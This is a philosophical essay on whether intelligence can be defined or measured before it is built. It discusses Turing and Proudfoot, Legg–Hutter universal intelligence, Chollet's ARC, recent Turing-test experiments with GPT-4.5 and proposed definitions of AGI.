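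The plural view may also exaggerate how separate the abilities are. Psychologists have long found that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The abilities could still be distinct despite this correlation, but it would be misleading to call them unrelated.

### Stating the question without the word "intelligence"

The doubts *On the Measure of a Model* raised about "intelligence" also apply to "AGI". If the verdict depends on the chosen standard, as *The Relativity of AGI* and Aguilera Briones argue, the sentence "This laboratory has built AGI" is neither true nor false until someone specifies the standard.

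This view does not imply that nobody can build AGI. If a machine met every competing standard, it would not matter which was correct, just as someone two metres tall is tall even though nobody has settled where tallness begins. Disagreement over the definition helps a sceptic only while machines meet some standards and fail others.

The philosopher David Chalmers showed how to argue for an intelligence explosion without using the disputed word. In such an explosion, people build a machine more intelligent than themselves, that machine builds a better one, and so on. Chalmers expected the objection that there is no single quantity called intelligence for the machines to have more of, so in his essay *The Singularity* (2010) he restated the argument using two placeholders.

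The argument that machines could come to surpass human abilities can be made without mentioning intelligence, though each of its steps could be false. Let *G* be some capacity such that a system with more of it is better at making systems with still more. The ability to design AI systems is an obvious candidate. Let *H* be any other capacity that someone cares about, such as skill at scientific reasoning. If people can build a machine that exceeds them in *G*, its successors should exceed it in turn. If *H* tends to rise with *G*, then *H* will rise too.

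The same method works for human-level AI. One can ask whether a machine could learn a language from examples, plan a journey, find the flaw in a proof or run an experiment, each as well as people do, instead of asking whether it could be intelligent. A critic who thinks human-level AI is impossible then has to name a capacity that no machine could have and explain why. The vagueness of "intelligence" is not enough to support the objection, because these questions don't use the word.

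Chalmers's method concedes some points to the critic. Anyone who adopts it can no longer claim that intelligence is a single scale, or that a machine is intelligent in some sense beyond having the listed capacities. The list may omit something important that nobody has named. Some of its entries will also be vague, since "planning" covers nearly as many activities as "game" does. His argument about an explosion also requires *H* to rise with *G*, which is a claim about how capacities are connected and needs evidence. If the capacities turned out to be largely independent, machines might improve quickly at one and remain poor at another.

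Some of the capacities that people value most raise another difficulty, because testing them requires asking people how they respond. A programmer can check whether a program sorts a list correctly without asking anyone, but not whether a machine tells good jokes or comforts the bereaved.

### Turing on intelligence as an emotional concept

Turing had suggested in 1948 that all judgements of intelligence are partly like this. In "Intelligence as an emotional concept", the last section of his report *Intelligent Machinery* for the National Physical Laboratory, he wrote that whether people regard something as intelligent depends as much on their own "state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. If they can explain and predict its behaviour, or see little plan in it, they are little tempted to call it intelligent. Two people might therefore disagree about the same object because one of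 them has found out the rules it follows.

Turing then described an experiment, which *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) quotes in full. It needs three men and a "paper machine", a set of written rules for playing chess that a person carries out with pencil and paper. *A* and *C* are rather poor players, and *B* operates the paper machine. *C* plays from one room against an opponent in another, without knowing whether the moves come from *A* or from the rules. Turing wrote that *C* might find it quite hard to tell, and that he had tried a less tidy version of the experiment.

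*B* and *C* see the same moves, but *B* knows where each one comes from because he has just worked it out from the rules, while *C* sees only an opponent who seems to have a plan. Elsewhere in the report, Turing wrote that playing against a paper machine gives a definite feeling of pitting one's wits against something alive.

The philosopher Diane Proudfoot thinks that this section explains Turing's more famous test. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, he replaced the question of whether machines can think with whether a computer could do well in an imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer, both hidden, and has to say which is which. Most readers have taken Turing for a behaviourist, who held that a machine is intelligent if it behaves intelligently. Proudfoot objects that if behaviour were all that mattered, Turing could have set the computer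 a series of tasks, without a hidden human rival or deception. She argues that the game makes sense if he was testing how the interrogator responds.

On her interpretation, Turing thought of intelligence as response-dependent, as many philosophers think of colour. The usual formula for such a concept has two directions: a thing is red if, and only if, it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. Her criterion for intelligence has only one. A computer *x* is intelligent, or thinks, **if**

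- someone plays the imitation game with *x* in the actual world,
- the game is unrestricted, so that the interrogator may raise almost any topic, and
- *x* appears intelligent to an average interrogator, meaning one who is not an expert on machines.

Turing first imagined a game in which a man tries to pass as a woman. A computer playing the game does well if it fools interrogators at least as often as the man does.

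The clause about the actual world deals with a well-known counterexample, an imagined machine that stores a reply to every possible conversation and passes the test by looking up the answers. Its table of replies would be too large to exist, so it does not count against a criterion for real machines. Turing's colleague Newman made a similar point about chess in a 1952 radio discussion, saying that the Manchester computer could find the best move by analysing every possible game, if nobody minded waiting thousands of millions of years.

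Proudfoot leaves out "and only if" because Turing said explicitly that an intelligent machine might fail because it thought too differently from us to pass for a person. The criterion therefore states a sufficient condition for intelligence but not a necessary one, so a critic cannot use it to show that a machine is *not* intelligent, however badly it plays.

Peter Millican and Bernardo Gonçalves think that Proudfoot reads too much into Turing's word "emotional". They take Turing to have been warning against prejudice, especially the prejudice that no machine could ever think. Proudfoot (2022), in *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'*, answers that Turing used the word in several ways. He dismissed some objections as "purely emotional", but he also called the idea of intelligence itself "emotional rather than mathematical", and it is essential to his game that the interrogator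 imagine intelligence in the machine. Her reading fits the 1948 text better than theirs, although Turing's remarks are brief and he may not have had a worked-out theory.

### Wheeler's objections

Michael Wheeler of the University of Stirling accepts that Turing treated intelligence as response-dependent but thinks that Proudfoot has picked the wrong kind of response-dependence. Wheeler (2020), in *Deceptive Appearances*, distinguishes two models:

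| | Transparency model | Reference-fixing model |
|---|---|---|
| Example | Red | Water |
| Role of people's responses | To be red is just to look red to normal observers in normal light | Wetness, lack of colour and so on pick out a substance whose nature people can discover later |
| What finally decides | The responses | The underlying nature, in this case H₂O |
| Could the right observers be wrong? | No | Yes, as with fool's gold |

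Proudfoot wrote in a footnote that it would be anachronistic to ask which of these Turing meant, and that his remarks suggest both. Wheeler argues that she has nevertheless committed herself to transparency, because she holds that facts about a machine's inner computation are no evidence that it is intelligent. That is true if being intelligent is only a matter of drawing a certain response. On the reference-fixing model, however, intelligence might turn out to be a particular inner computation, much as water turned out to be H₂O.

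He then raises several difficulties for transparency, one of which concerns experts. Turing excluded them from the game because people who know how a program works will be reluctant to call it intelligent, and he clearly thought they could be mistaken. If intelligence is only how a machine appears to non-experts, the expert is mistaken merely because she disagrees with people who know less. On the reference-fixing model, any mistake she makes is about what is going on inside the machine.

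Wheeler also sees a threat of circularity. People can explain what it is to be red by mentioning sensations of red, which are not red. But an interrogator's verdict is an exercise of intelligence, so an account of intelligence in terms of such verdicts seems to use what it was supposed to explain. Wheeler claims only that the reference-fixing model avoids this problem, not that the problem is fatal. On that model, the verdict picks out intelligence but does not constitute it. The model also allows people to withdraw their verdict if a machine passes the test and engineers later find that it worked by some shallow trick.

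Proudfoot announced in 2022 that she would answer Wheeler in a further paper, *Intelligence Naturalized, Turing-Style*. In her published work, she compares her view with a theory of colour on which light helps to explain why people see red, but no kind of light is enough to make a thing red without reference to how people see it. Similarly, she says, the brain may be a computing machine, but no computation is enough for thinking. She could therefore reply to Wheeler's complaint that she ignores inner processes by saying that, on her view, they help to cause the response. That would not answer his point about experts. On that point, she relies on the idea that a good test keeps out bias, and that close knowledge of the mechanism is one source of bias.

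Wheeler's alternative has its own problem, which comes from the plural view. A reference-fixing concept needs an underlying nature to refer to. Water has one, but "jade" turned out to cover two different minerals. If Minsky and Putnam are right, the things people call intelligent may have hundreds of different mechanisms inside them. The interrogators' verdicts would then pick out no single computational profile, and nothing would determine whether they were correct.

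But if there is such a profile, the analysis premise at most describes the current state of science. People used water and fire for thousands of years before they knew what either was.

### The AI effect

Any view that makes intelligence depend on judges has to account for judges changing their minds. Researchers use the term "AI effect" for the tendency to stop counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. Turing described this tendency in the 1952 radio discussion, when there was little AI. He said that when people learn how a machine does something clever, they find the method "really rather base" and decline to call it thinking. He added that one might be tempted to define thinking as "those mental processes that we don't understand".

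Chess is the best-known case. In the 1940s people regarded it as a model of intellectual activity, which is why Turing chose it for his experiment. In February 1996, the month IBM's computer Deep Blue first won a game against the world champion Garry Kasparov, the *New York Times* quoted the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter: "My God, I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." Proudfoot cites the remark as confirmation that Turing correctly predicted this reaction.

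Some of this is moving the goalposts, but Hofstadter may have learned something about chess. People who play chess well can usually do many other things that require thought, so skill at chess was good evidence of a wider ability in people. Deep Blue showed that a machine could play superbly without that wider ability, by searching through enormous numbers of positions. A person who then stops treating chess as a sign of general intelligence has corrected a mistaken belief about chess and need not have changed what she means by "intelligence".

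In *The Society of Mind*, Minsky wrote that "intelligence" is our name for whichever problem-solving processes we do not yet understand. He was content for the word's meaning to keep shifting as psychology advanced, and compared the concept to "the unexplored regions of Africa", which disappear as people explore them.

If that is what the word means, people would never call a machine intelligent once they understood how it worked. This reverses the construction premise, which says that we must understand intelligence to build an intelligent machine. Turing drew this consequence himself on the radio, saying that to make a thinking machine would be to make one that does interesting things without our really understanding how. He presented this as a temptation, not as his considered view. It would also be an odd basis for a science, since a person does not become less intelligent when neurologists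 learn more about her brain.

Shlomo Danziger instead argues that Turing thought a machine would be intelligent when society came to see it as intelligent, and that the imitation game was only a means of bringing this about. Proudfoot points out that Turing thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by a Gallup poll, and that, since he expected people to keep saying "but I wouldn't call it thinking", he would hardly have relied on the game to persuade them.

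*Computational Modeling and Consciousness 5* (2023), a blog essay, observes that many more people would now agree that computers can exhibit intelligence than would have in 1950, though others have reacted to computers' successes in the opposite way. It reads Turing as recommending that people reproduce conversation in a machine before returning to the question of whether machines can think.

### Whether dependence on the judge helps the objection

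A critic who wants to use this view against AI has to defend the premise that nobody can build a thing whose nature depends partly on its observers. That premise is hard to believe, since dyers make red cloth and comedians write funny jokes. Many philosophers count sweetness as response-dependent, yet the chemist Constantin Fahlberg discovered a new sweet substance by accident in 1879, when nobody knew how the tongue detects sweetness. He noticed a sweet taste on his hands after working in his laboratory, and it came from saccharin, which is chemically quite unlike sugar.

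Gonçalves defends something close to the critic's premise. He argues that an "emotional" concept is a "mathematically empty notion", and that nobody, including Turing, could use such a notion to get close to building an intelligent machine. Proudfoot replies that builders need to know when they have succeeded, and that they can learn this from a test even if it gives no instructions for building the machine. Researchers could also use the test to guide their work by setting a series of harder games, in which the human rival is first a child and later an adult. Modern practice gives her some support, since developers routinely train language models on people's ratings of their answers without a theory of what makes an answer good.

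Gonçalves argues more convincingly that a builder who aims at the interrogator's response will produce a machine that deceives and does not think. Saccharin tastes sweet but supplies none of the energy that usually comes with sweetness, and a program might likewise converse convincingly but have few of the abilities that usually go with good conversation. Proudfoot answers that there is no reason to expect a program built only to deceive to do better than others in an unrestricted game. She notes that judges in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots, were extremely suspicious and would rather mistake a person for a machine than be fooled by a machine.

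Even so, if intelligence depends on the judge, the critic is right that a complete description of a machine's parts and program would not by itself settle whether the machine is intelligent. But the same is true of a person, whose brain also has to draw the right response from others. If the transparency model is correct, a machine that draws that response under fair conditions is intelligent, whatever is inside it. It qualifies only provisionally on the reference-fixing model, until somebody finds a relevant difference inside.

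### What happened when people played the game

Researchers have run the Turing test many times. *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) reports a simplified version in which each participant talked to one partner for five minutes and then judged whether it was human. Participants judged real people to be human 67 per cent of the time, OpenAI's model GPT-4 54 per cent of the time, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple written rules, 22 per cent of the time.

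A third of the time, participants talking to a real person did not believe that they were, which shows what is wrong with the simplified version. Wheeler describes a similar bias in earlier tests that presented contestants one at a time, and suggests that judges overcompensate because they do not want to be fooled. When an interrogator compares two contestants directly, general suspicion affects both equally.

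In 2025 the same two researchers, then at the University of California San Diego, reported a three-party Turing test, later published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, each interrogator used a split screen to chat with a person and an AI system at the same time, and after five minutes had to choose which was the person. Nearly 500 people took part across the experiments, some of them students at the university and others recruited online. Interrogators who could not tell the two apart would choose the machine half the time.

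| System | How often interrogators chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a particular character | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, told to play the same character | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, without the character | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without the character | 36% |
| ELIZA | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 21% |

Interrogators therefore picked GPT-4.5 as the human significantly more often than they picked the real people, and could not reliably distinguish LLaMa from them. Turing had forecast in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* that by about the year 2000 an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes. When GPT-4.5 was playing a character, interrogators were right 27 per cent of the time. But they were right only 77 per cent of the time about ELIZA, which nobody thinks is intelligent, so Turing's forecast set a low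 standard.

The large effect of the character instructions is the hardest result to reconcile with the view that the test measures intelligence. GPT-4.5 had the same knowledge without them, but its success rate fell by half. Bergen said the models could appear human but were less able to work out for themselves how to do so. He said they won by making the kinds of mistakes people make, and concluded that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness. In the 2024 experiment, Jones and Bergen had also found that style and social or emotional cues mattered more to participants' decisions than traditional notions of intelligence.

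Later tests have not overturned the result, though they are small. UC San Diego mentions a separate replication with fifteen-minute conversations and refers to models that passed as human at either length. Researchers in Finland expected a less widely spoken language and a local culture to make imitation harder. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) reports 36 games in which 17 of the interrogators' final judgements were correct, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Subtracting wrong judgements from correct ones and dividing by the number of games gives a score of 0.03, where 0 means chance. The model met the researchers' preregistered standard for passing. But with so few games, the data are compatible with true scores from about −0.3 to 0.36, so the interrogators might have been moderately good at spotting the machine and the experiment too small to show it.

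A third study, *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026), changed the format of the game by having 17 people and 19 language models hold timed group discussions in which everyone was both contestant and judge. Participants sometimes mistook models for people. The researchers concluded that human traits are still identifiable in conversation but no longer unambiguous.

The headline figures for GPT-4.5 don't clearly show that it has met Proudfoot's criterion. The game took place in the actual world, the conversation was open and the interrogators were not chosen as experts. But the researchers compared the model with the person it was playing against, whereas Turing's standard was a man's success at passing as a woman. The interrogators also had to judge which partner was human, not which was intelligent, and some may have rejected a machine because it seemed too clever. The criterion allows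 for an intelligent machine to fail, but a machine that passes by seeming ordinary is a harder case. Wheeler takes "appears intelligent" in Proudfoot's criterion to mean only that the machine fools interrogators often enough, so a well-chosen spelling mistake could help to make a machine intelligent under that interpretation.

Philosophers disagree about what passing the Turing test would show. Rapaport (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Turing Test*, distinguishes people who infer that a model which passes shows signs of thinking from people who accept that it passes but deny that it is intelligent. The second group cannot hold that intelligence depends only on how suitable judges respond. They may say that the judges were unsuitable or the conversations too short, in which case a longer test with better judges could prove them wrong. Or they may say that something is missing inside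 the machine, in which case they must say what it is.

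## The view that intelligence can be defined and measured

Several people claim to have defined intelligence, and anyone who thinks it can't be analysed has to address their definitions. These range from a mathematical formula that applies to every possible agent to a checklist of an educated adult's mental abilities.

Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter of the Australian National University proposed the formula in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They compared psychologists' definitions of intelligence to find what the definitions shared. Most described an individual trying to achieve something in partly unknown surroundings. Legg and Hutter condensed this into the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then expressed each part of it mathematically.

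### The formula, term by term

An agent is anything that chooses actions. After each action, its environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, someone repeatedly tosses two coins and a player guesses how many heads will come up. The guess is the action, the fallen coins are the observation and the money won is the reward. With fair coins the best policy is to guess one head every time, but if the coins are biased, the player has to discover this from experience. Almost any task fits this format, because a goal can be set by rewarding the agent for achieving it.

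The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ in a set E.

- **E** contains every environment whose behaviour a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward never exceeds 1. There are infinitely many of these, and they supply the "wide range of environments".
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in environment μ. It represents the ability to achieve goals.
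- **K(μ)** is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, which mathematicians call its Kolmogorov complexity. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a short program can print it, whereas a trillion random digits almost certainly have no description much shorter than themselves.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program length halves it, so success in simple environments counts for most.

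Some weighting is unavoidable, since giving infinitely many environments equal weight would not produce a finite total. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but it gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests count 10 as the right answer, so they implicitly test whether people use the razor. An agent that uses it will do well on average if simple environments carry more weight.

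*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls the attempt at a definition conscientious but rejects Occam's razor as a justification for the weights. The razor is a rule for choosing between explanations, and a person could follow it without agreeing that success in simple worlds is better evidence of intelligence than success in complicated ones.

The formula gives sensible results for simple agents. An agent that acts at random scores low, and so does the chess computer Deep Blue, because chess is one environment among infinitely many and has a small weight. A simple program that records which action has brought the most reward after each observation, and usually repeats that action, scores higher than Deep Blue because it can exploit simple patterns in almost any environment. AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had defined earlier, scores highest. Before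 each action, AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience, gives the simpler ones more weight and picks the action with the greatest expected reward.

No computer can run AIXI or calculate Υ exactly, because no program can work out K for every case. Legg and Hutter reply that they are offering a definition, not a test. They compare it to the definition of a random sequence as one with no regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but statisticians can check for many. If they redefined "random" as "passes our tests", someone could construct a regular sequence that passed.

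Legg and Hutter deliberately ignore what happens inside the agent. They accept that a gigantic table of stored answers would be intelligent if it performed well enough, and they consider understanding and consciousness relevant only if they measurably affect performance. They also report that perhaps the most common criticism of their work was that it was obviously wrong because nobody could define intelligence with an equation. None of these critics explained the error, including one who was asked directly.

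### The choice of reference machine

Legg and Hutter's definition has an error, or at least a gap. A program's length depends on the programming language, so they measure K on a fixed "reference machine", an abstract computer that can run any program, but there are infinitely many such machines to choose from.

A simple example with three environments and two agents shows why the choice of reference machine matters. Agent A collects the full reward in environment 1 and nothing elsewhere, while agent B fails in environment 1 and succeeds in the other two. On another reference machine, environment 3 might have the shortest program and environment 1 the longest.

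| | K (weight) on one machine | K (weight) on another | A's reward | B's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment 1 | 1 (0.5) | 3 (0.125) | 1 | 0 |
| Environment 2 | 2 (0.25) | 2 (0.25) | 0 | 1 |
| Environment 3 | 3 (0.125) | 1 (0.5) | 0 | 1 |

On the original machine, A scores 0.5 and B scores 0.25 + 0.125 = 0.375, so A is more intelligent. On the other machine, A scores 0.125 and B scores 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, so B is more intelligent, even though neither agent has changed.

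A well-known theorem shows that K differs between two reference machines by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes one machine imitate the other. A few bits hardly matter when measuring the complexity of a very long file. But Υ depends on 2^(−K), so a difference of two bits multiplies or divides a weight by four, as it did for environments 1 and 3. Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that a new reference machine could change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple.

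Eight years later, *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proved that a suitable choice of weights can reverse almost any verdict. AIXI, for example, is built for one set of weights. Whatever its first action is, there is an environment where that action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. Because this environment is computable, a new set of weights can give it 99.9 per cent of the total and leave the rest to all the others. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, while an agent that begins with a different action scores at least 0.999.

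The same method can give a stupid agent a high score. For any computable policy, even doing nothing, one can construct an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives no further reward once it deviates. If this environment has enough weight, doing nothing scores arbitrarily close to the maximum. An AIXI with these weights as its initial beliefs will also do nothing, because it expects to lose all future reward if it acts, unless it expects almost no reward from continuing to do nothing. Leike and Hutter call these weights a "dogmatic prior". They conclude that Legg–Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is a theory of intelligence only relative to a reference machine.

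These weights are contrived, and Leike and Hutter say that people should regard the machines behind them as unnatural, so the proof doesn't refute Legg and Hutter's expectation about simple machines. But nobody has found a good criterion for a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to derive one from how easily each machine simulates the others, and proved that the calculation gives no definite answer. One could instead allow only machines that can simulate a standard machine with a short program. But that requires choosing the standard machine, and a rigged machine can still qualify. When the margin for a dogmatic prior is one part in a thousand, the rigged machine needs only ten extra bits to run the standard machine's programs.

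Legg and Hutter give a precise definition of intelligence for each reference machine, but no reason to prefer one machine over another. Choosing a machine means deciding which environments matter most, and Legg and Hutter had hoped that people would not have to make that decision.

### Chollet on skill and learning

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, argues in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence should be measured relative to human abilities, not on one absolute scale. He also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about what to measure. He thinks that performance, however broad, is poor evidence of intelligence unless one knows how the system came by it.

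A developer can give a program as much skill as she likes, either by writing her own knowledge into it or by giving it unlimited training data. Chollet imagines a program that stores a good action for a huge number of situations in a video game and, in a new situation, copies the action stored for the most similar one. With enough data it could beat any player, but it would be useless at a different game. His real example is OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. It handled only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players who were not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

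Chollet instead defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills across a range of tasks. A fair measurement has to account for what the system knew at the start, how much it practised, and how different the final test is from the practice. If two students start with the same knowledge and practise for the same number of hours, the more intelligent one ends up with more skill.

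His formal account separates the learner from what it produces. The learner practises a task and generates a "skill program", which must then handle new situations. When engineers train a neural network to play a game, the training procedure counts as the intelligent system, and the finished network is only a record of what that procedure learned. This departs from ordinary usage, since most people who ask whether an AI system is intelligent are asking about the finished network.

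Efficiency is always relative to a range of tasks, and Chollet argues that no range is right for every purpose. He cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that all problem-solving methods do equally well on average if every possible problem counts equally. Legg and Hutter had already answered that their formula gives problems unequal weights. This is a good defence of the formula, but it leaves open where the weights come from. Chollet's evidence about people is more persuasive. People are good at finding a short route through a handful of points on a map, but when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. They can solve puzzles about packing shapes in two dimensions, but they struggle in three and can hardly begin in four. Chollet compares intelligence to physical fitness, which helps a person run, swim and climb but would not equip anyone for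 life on Venus.

He therefore recommends measuring machines on tasks that people can do with only the knowledge they are born with. He takes that knowledge to consist of basic assumptions about objects, agents with goals, small numbers, and shape and space. His set of puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), relies on these four kinds of assumption and avoids language and other learned symbols.

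The hardest part of applying Chollet's measure is accounting for prior knowledge. Chollet concedes that psychologists have not established exactly what people know at birth, and it is at least as hard to say what a language model already knows about a puzzle after training on a vast amount of text. His formalism also assumes a fixed reference machine, so anyone who uses it to measure program lengths has to choose one.

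Other precise definitions conflict with Chollet's on clear cases. Ng (2025), in *On the Definition of Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the ability to take examples of a concept and produce further examples that chosen judges cannot tell from the originals. On this definition, a system that has stopped learning may be highly intelligent, and so may one that relies on memory. Ng treats the efficiency that Chollet measures as a separate matter. His definition is also so broad that it counts a species that reproduces itself as showing intelligence. A critic could fairly say that these researchers have given precise definitions but have not agreed on what they are defining.

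### Scoring machines on human abilities

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. The group did not search for one underlying quantity. Its members include Kevin McGrew, a psychologist who helped develop the theory behind the definition, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI.

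That theory, the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, comes from a century of mental testing. Psychologists gave people many different tests, used statistics to find which scores rise and fall together, and then sorted abilities into broad groups, each containing narrower ones. McGrew's list has sixteen broad abilities. As *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) explains, Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, such as smell and touch, and derived ten domains from the rest. Each domain is worth 10 per cent of the total score, and a system that scores 100 per cent counts as an AGI.

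| Domain (each out of 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
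| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

Many of the tasks are easy for people. For example, a system has to know whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread, and remember the gist of a story it encountered earlier. GPT-5 earned full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories. OpenAI has released stronger models since, so GPT-5's total is a poor guide to AI in late 2026. But its scores show that a system can be far better than most people at some things and still fall well short of the definition.

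This approach suits the plural view of intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues say that human cognition is not a single capability, and their definition is compatible with this because a list can be precise even if its items have nothing in common. The approach also answers part of the complaint, made by Pöppel's robot, that science lacks even a classification of mental functions. Psychologists have one, though not everyone accepts it.

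The total score is less well supported than the classification. Aguilera Briones credits the definition with taking its categories from a theory that the definition's proponents cannot revise to suit themselves. But he points out that they had to decide for themselves how to adapt human tests to machines, which memory aids to allow, how to weight the domains and how to combine the scores. They also do not say whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted.

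The result can depend heavily on how the domain scores are combined and weighted. Adding them lets a strong domain make up for a weak one. Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root would instead reduce GPT-5's total from 57 per cent to zero, because it scored zero for storing memories. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, a 2026 paper that draws on the same psychological theory, uses five domains and gives half the total to sensory and motor ability. A machine with perfect reasoning but no body could score at most 50 per cent on that scale, while Hendrycks and colleagues would deduct nothing for the missing body. They wanted to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors", which is reasonable, but critics who think that intelligence requires a body will say that this assumes what they dispute.

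Legg and Hutter had raised a deeper worry about an earlier proposal of this kind. As with chess, a high score on an intelligence test is good evidence of wider ability in a person but not in a machine, which might be a bundle of programs for exactly those questions and "next to useless" at anything else. Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this risk by specifying kinds of task rather than a fixed set of questions, so testers can always write new ones. They also test narrow abilities separately, so that a strength in one is less likely to hide a weakness in another. Neither precaution guarantees that a high score means the same in a machine as in a person.

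### Generality relative to a distribution of tasks

Reference machines, ranges of tasks and domain weights are all ways of deciding how much each task counts. In January 2026 Angshul Majumdar argued in *The Relativity of AGI* that no definition of general intelligence can avoid this decision. He defines a system's generality as its average score on tasks drawn from a distribution, which specifies how likely each task is to come up. The system must keep within a budget of time, memory, data and tools.

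In the toy case, whether agent A or agent B is more general depends entirely on the mix of tasks. If three-quarters of the tasks come from environment 1, A averages 0.75 and B averages 0.25. If only a quarter do, the averages are reversed.

Majumdar also claims that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can stop a system from counting as an AGI, because it may shift weight onto tasks where the system fails badly. How serious this is depends on what counts as small. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and one task in a hundred is replaced. The average can then change by at most 0.01, so a system that had barely passed might fail, but one that had passed comfortably would still pass. If a small change can mean altering every task slightly, for example by rewording it, the average could fall sharply. That would be a real weakness, and testers can look for it by rewording the tasks.

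The paper also shows that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. This is an obstacle to perfect certification, but a laboratory can still test one particular system on a large sample of tasks and estimate its average score, much as pollsters estimate a vote.

The relativity argument weakens unqualified claims that a machine is generally intelligent, but it gives less support to the view that human-level AI is impossible. Velocity is also relative, since a passenger may be at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, yet engineers build fast trains and measure their speed. Majumdar also applies his argument to people, who fail at large sums that are trivial for machines. If people count as intelligent although their abilities suit a particular range of tasks, the same limitation cannot disqualify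 a machine.

### What a definition has to do to answer the objection

If these definitions are meant to capture what people ordinarily mean by "intelligence", they seem to fail. Few people would call a huge table of answers intelligent, as Legg and Hutter are prepared to do, or apply the word only to a training procedure. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" reduces to it. None of the definitions refutes the analysis premise if it means only that nobody has captured this ordinary notion in a formula that most people accept.

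The philosopher Rudolf Carnap described a different task, explication, which means replacing a concept, for some purpose, with a more exact one. The new concept should be precise, simple, useful for stating general truths, and similar to the old one, though it need not match it in every case. For example, people once called whales fish, but zoologists adopted a narrower concept of fish that excludes them. Objecting that the zoologists misreported ordinary usage would miss the point, because they were not trying to report it.

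Legg and Hutter's work fits this description better than their boldest remarks suggest. They say that their equation captures the concept of machine intelligence, but the short version of the paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, presents it as a way to better understand a "notoriously subjective and slippery concept". As an explication, the equation is simple and clearly connected to what experts say. Its weak point is precision, because the user has to choose the reference machine. Hendrycks and colleagues' definition is easier to apply and closer to what people mean by "human-level", but its weights were chosen partly for convenience.

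An explication is enough to answer a critic who says that researchers cannot know what they are trying to build. The critic can reply that the researchers will then have built something else and called it intelligence. That reply is fair if the new concept omits something important, and the critic should be able to say what it omits. A difference between the new concept and the ordinary one does not by itself show that anything important is missing.

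Engineers could have a perfect definition of intelligence and still not know how to build an intelligent machine. The clearest example is AIXI, which Hutter defined completely but no computer can run. AIXI shows that analysing a thing is not sufficient for building it, even if it is necessary, as the construction premise holds.

Chollet asks less of a definition than Carnap did. He wants only a target that leads researchers towards more flexible machines, and does not claim to have found the "one true" definition or expect wide agreement. A partly wrong target can still do this, as long as researchers change it when a machine reaches it by a shortcut. But a laboratory that reaches the target will still need a separate argument that its machine is intelligent.

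## The view that intelligence can be built without first being analysed

Although Hutter defined AIXI completely, nobody can build it. People who reject the construction premise think the reverse could also happen, with engineers building an intelligent machine before anyone can say what its intelligence consists of. The mathematician John von Neumann gave an early reason for this view on 20 September 1948, in a lecture at the Hixon Symposium in Pasadena, California.

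### Von Neumann on networks and their descriptions

Von Neumann, in *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, started from a result that Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had published five years earlier. They had replaced the nerve cell with a much simpler unit, which has a threshold of one or two and receives pulses through inputs that either excite or inhibit it. If at least that many exciting pulses arrive together, with no inhibiting pulse, the unit sends out a pulse a moment later.

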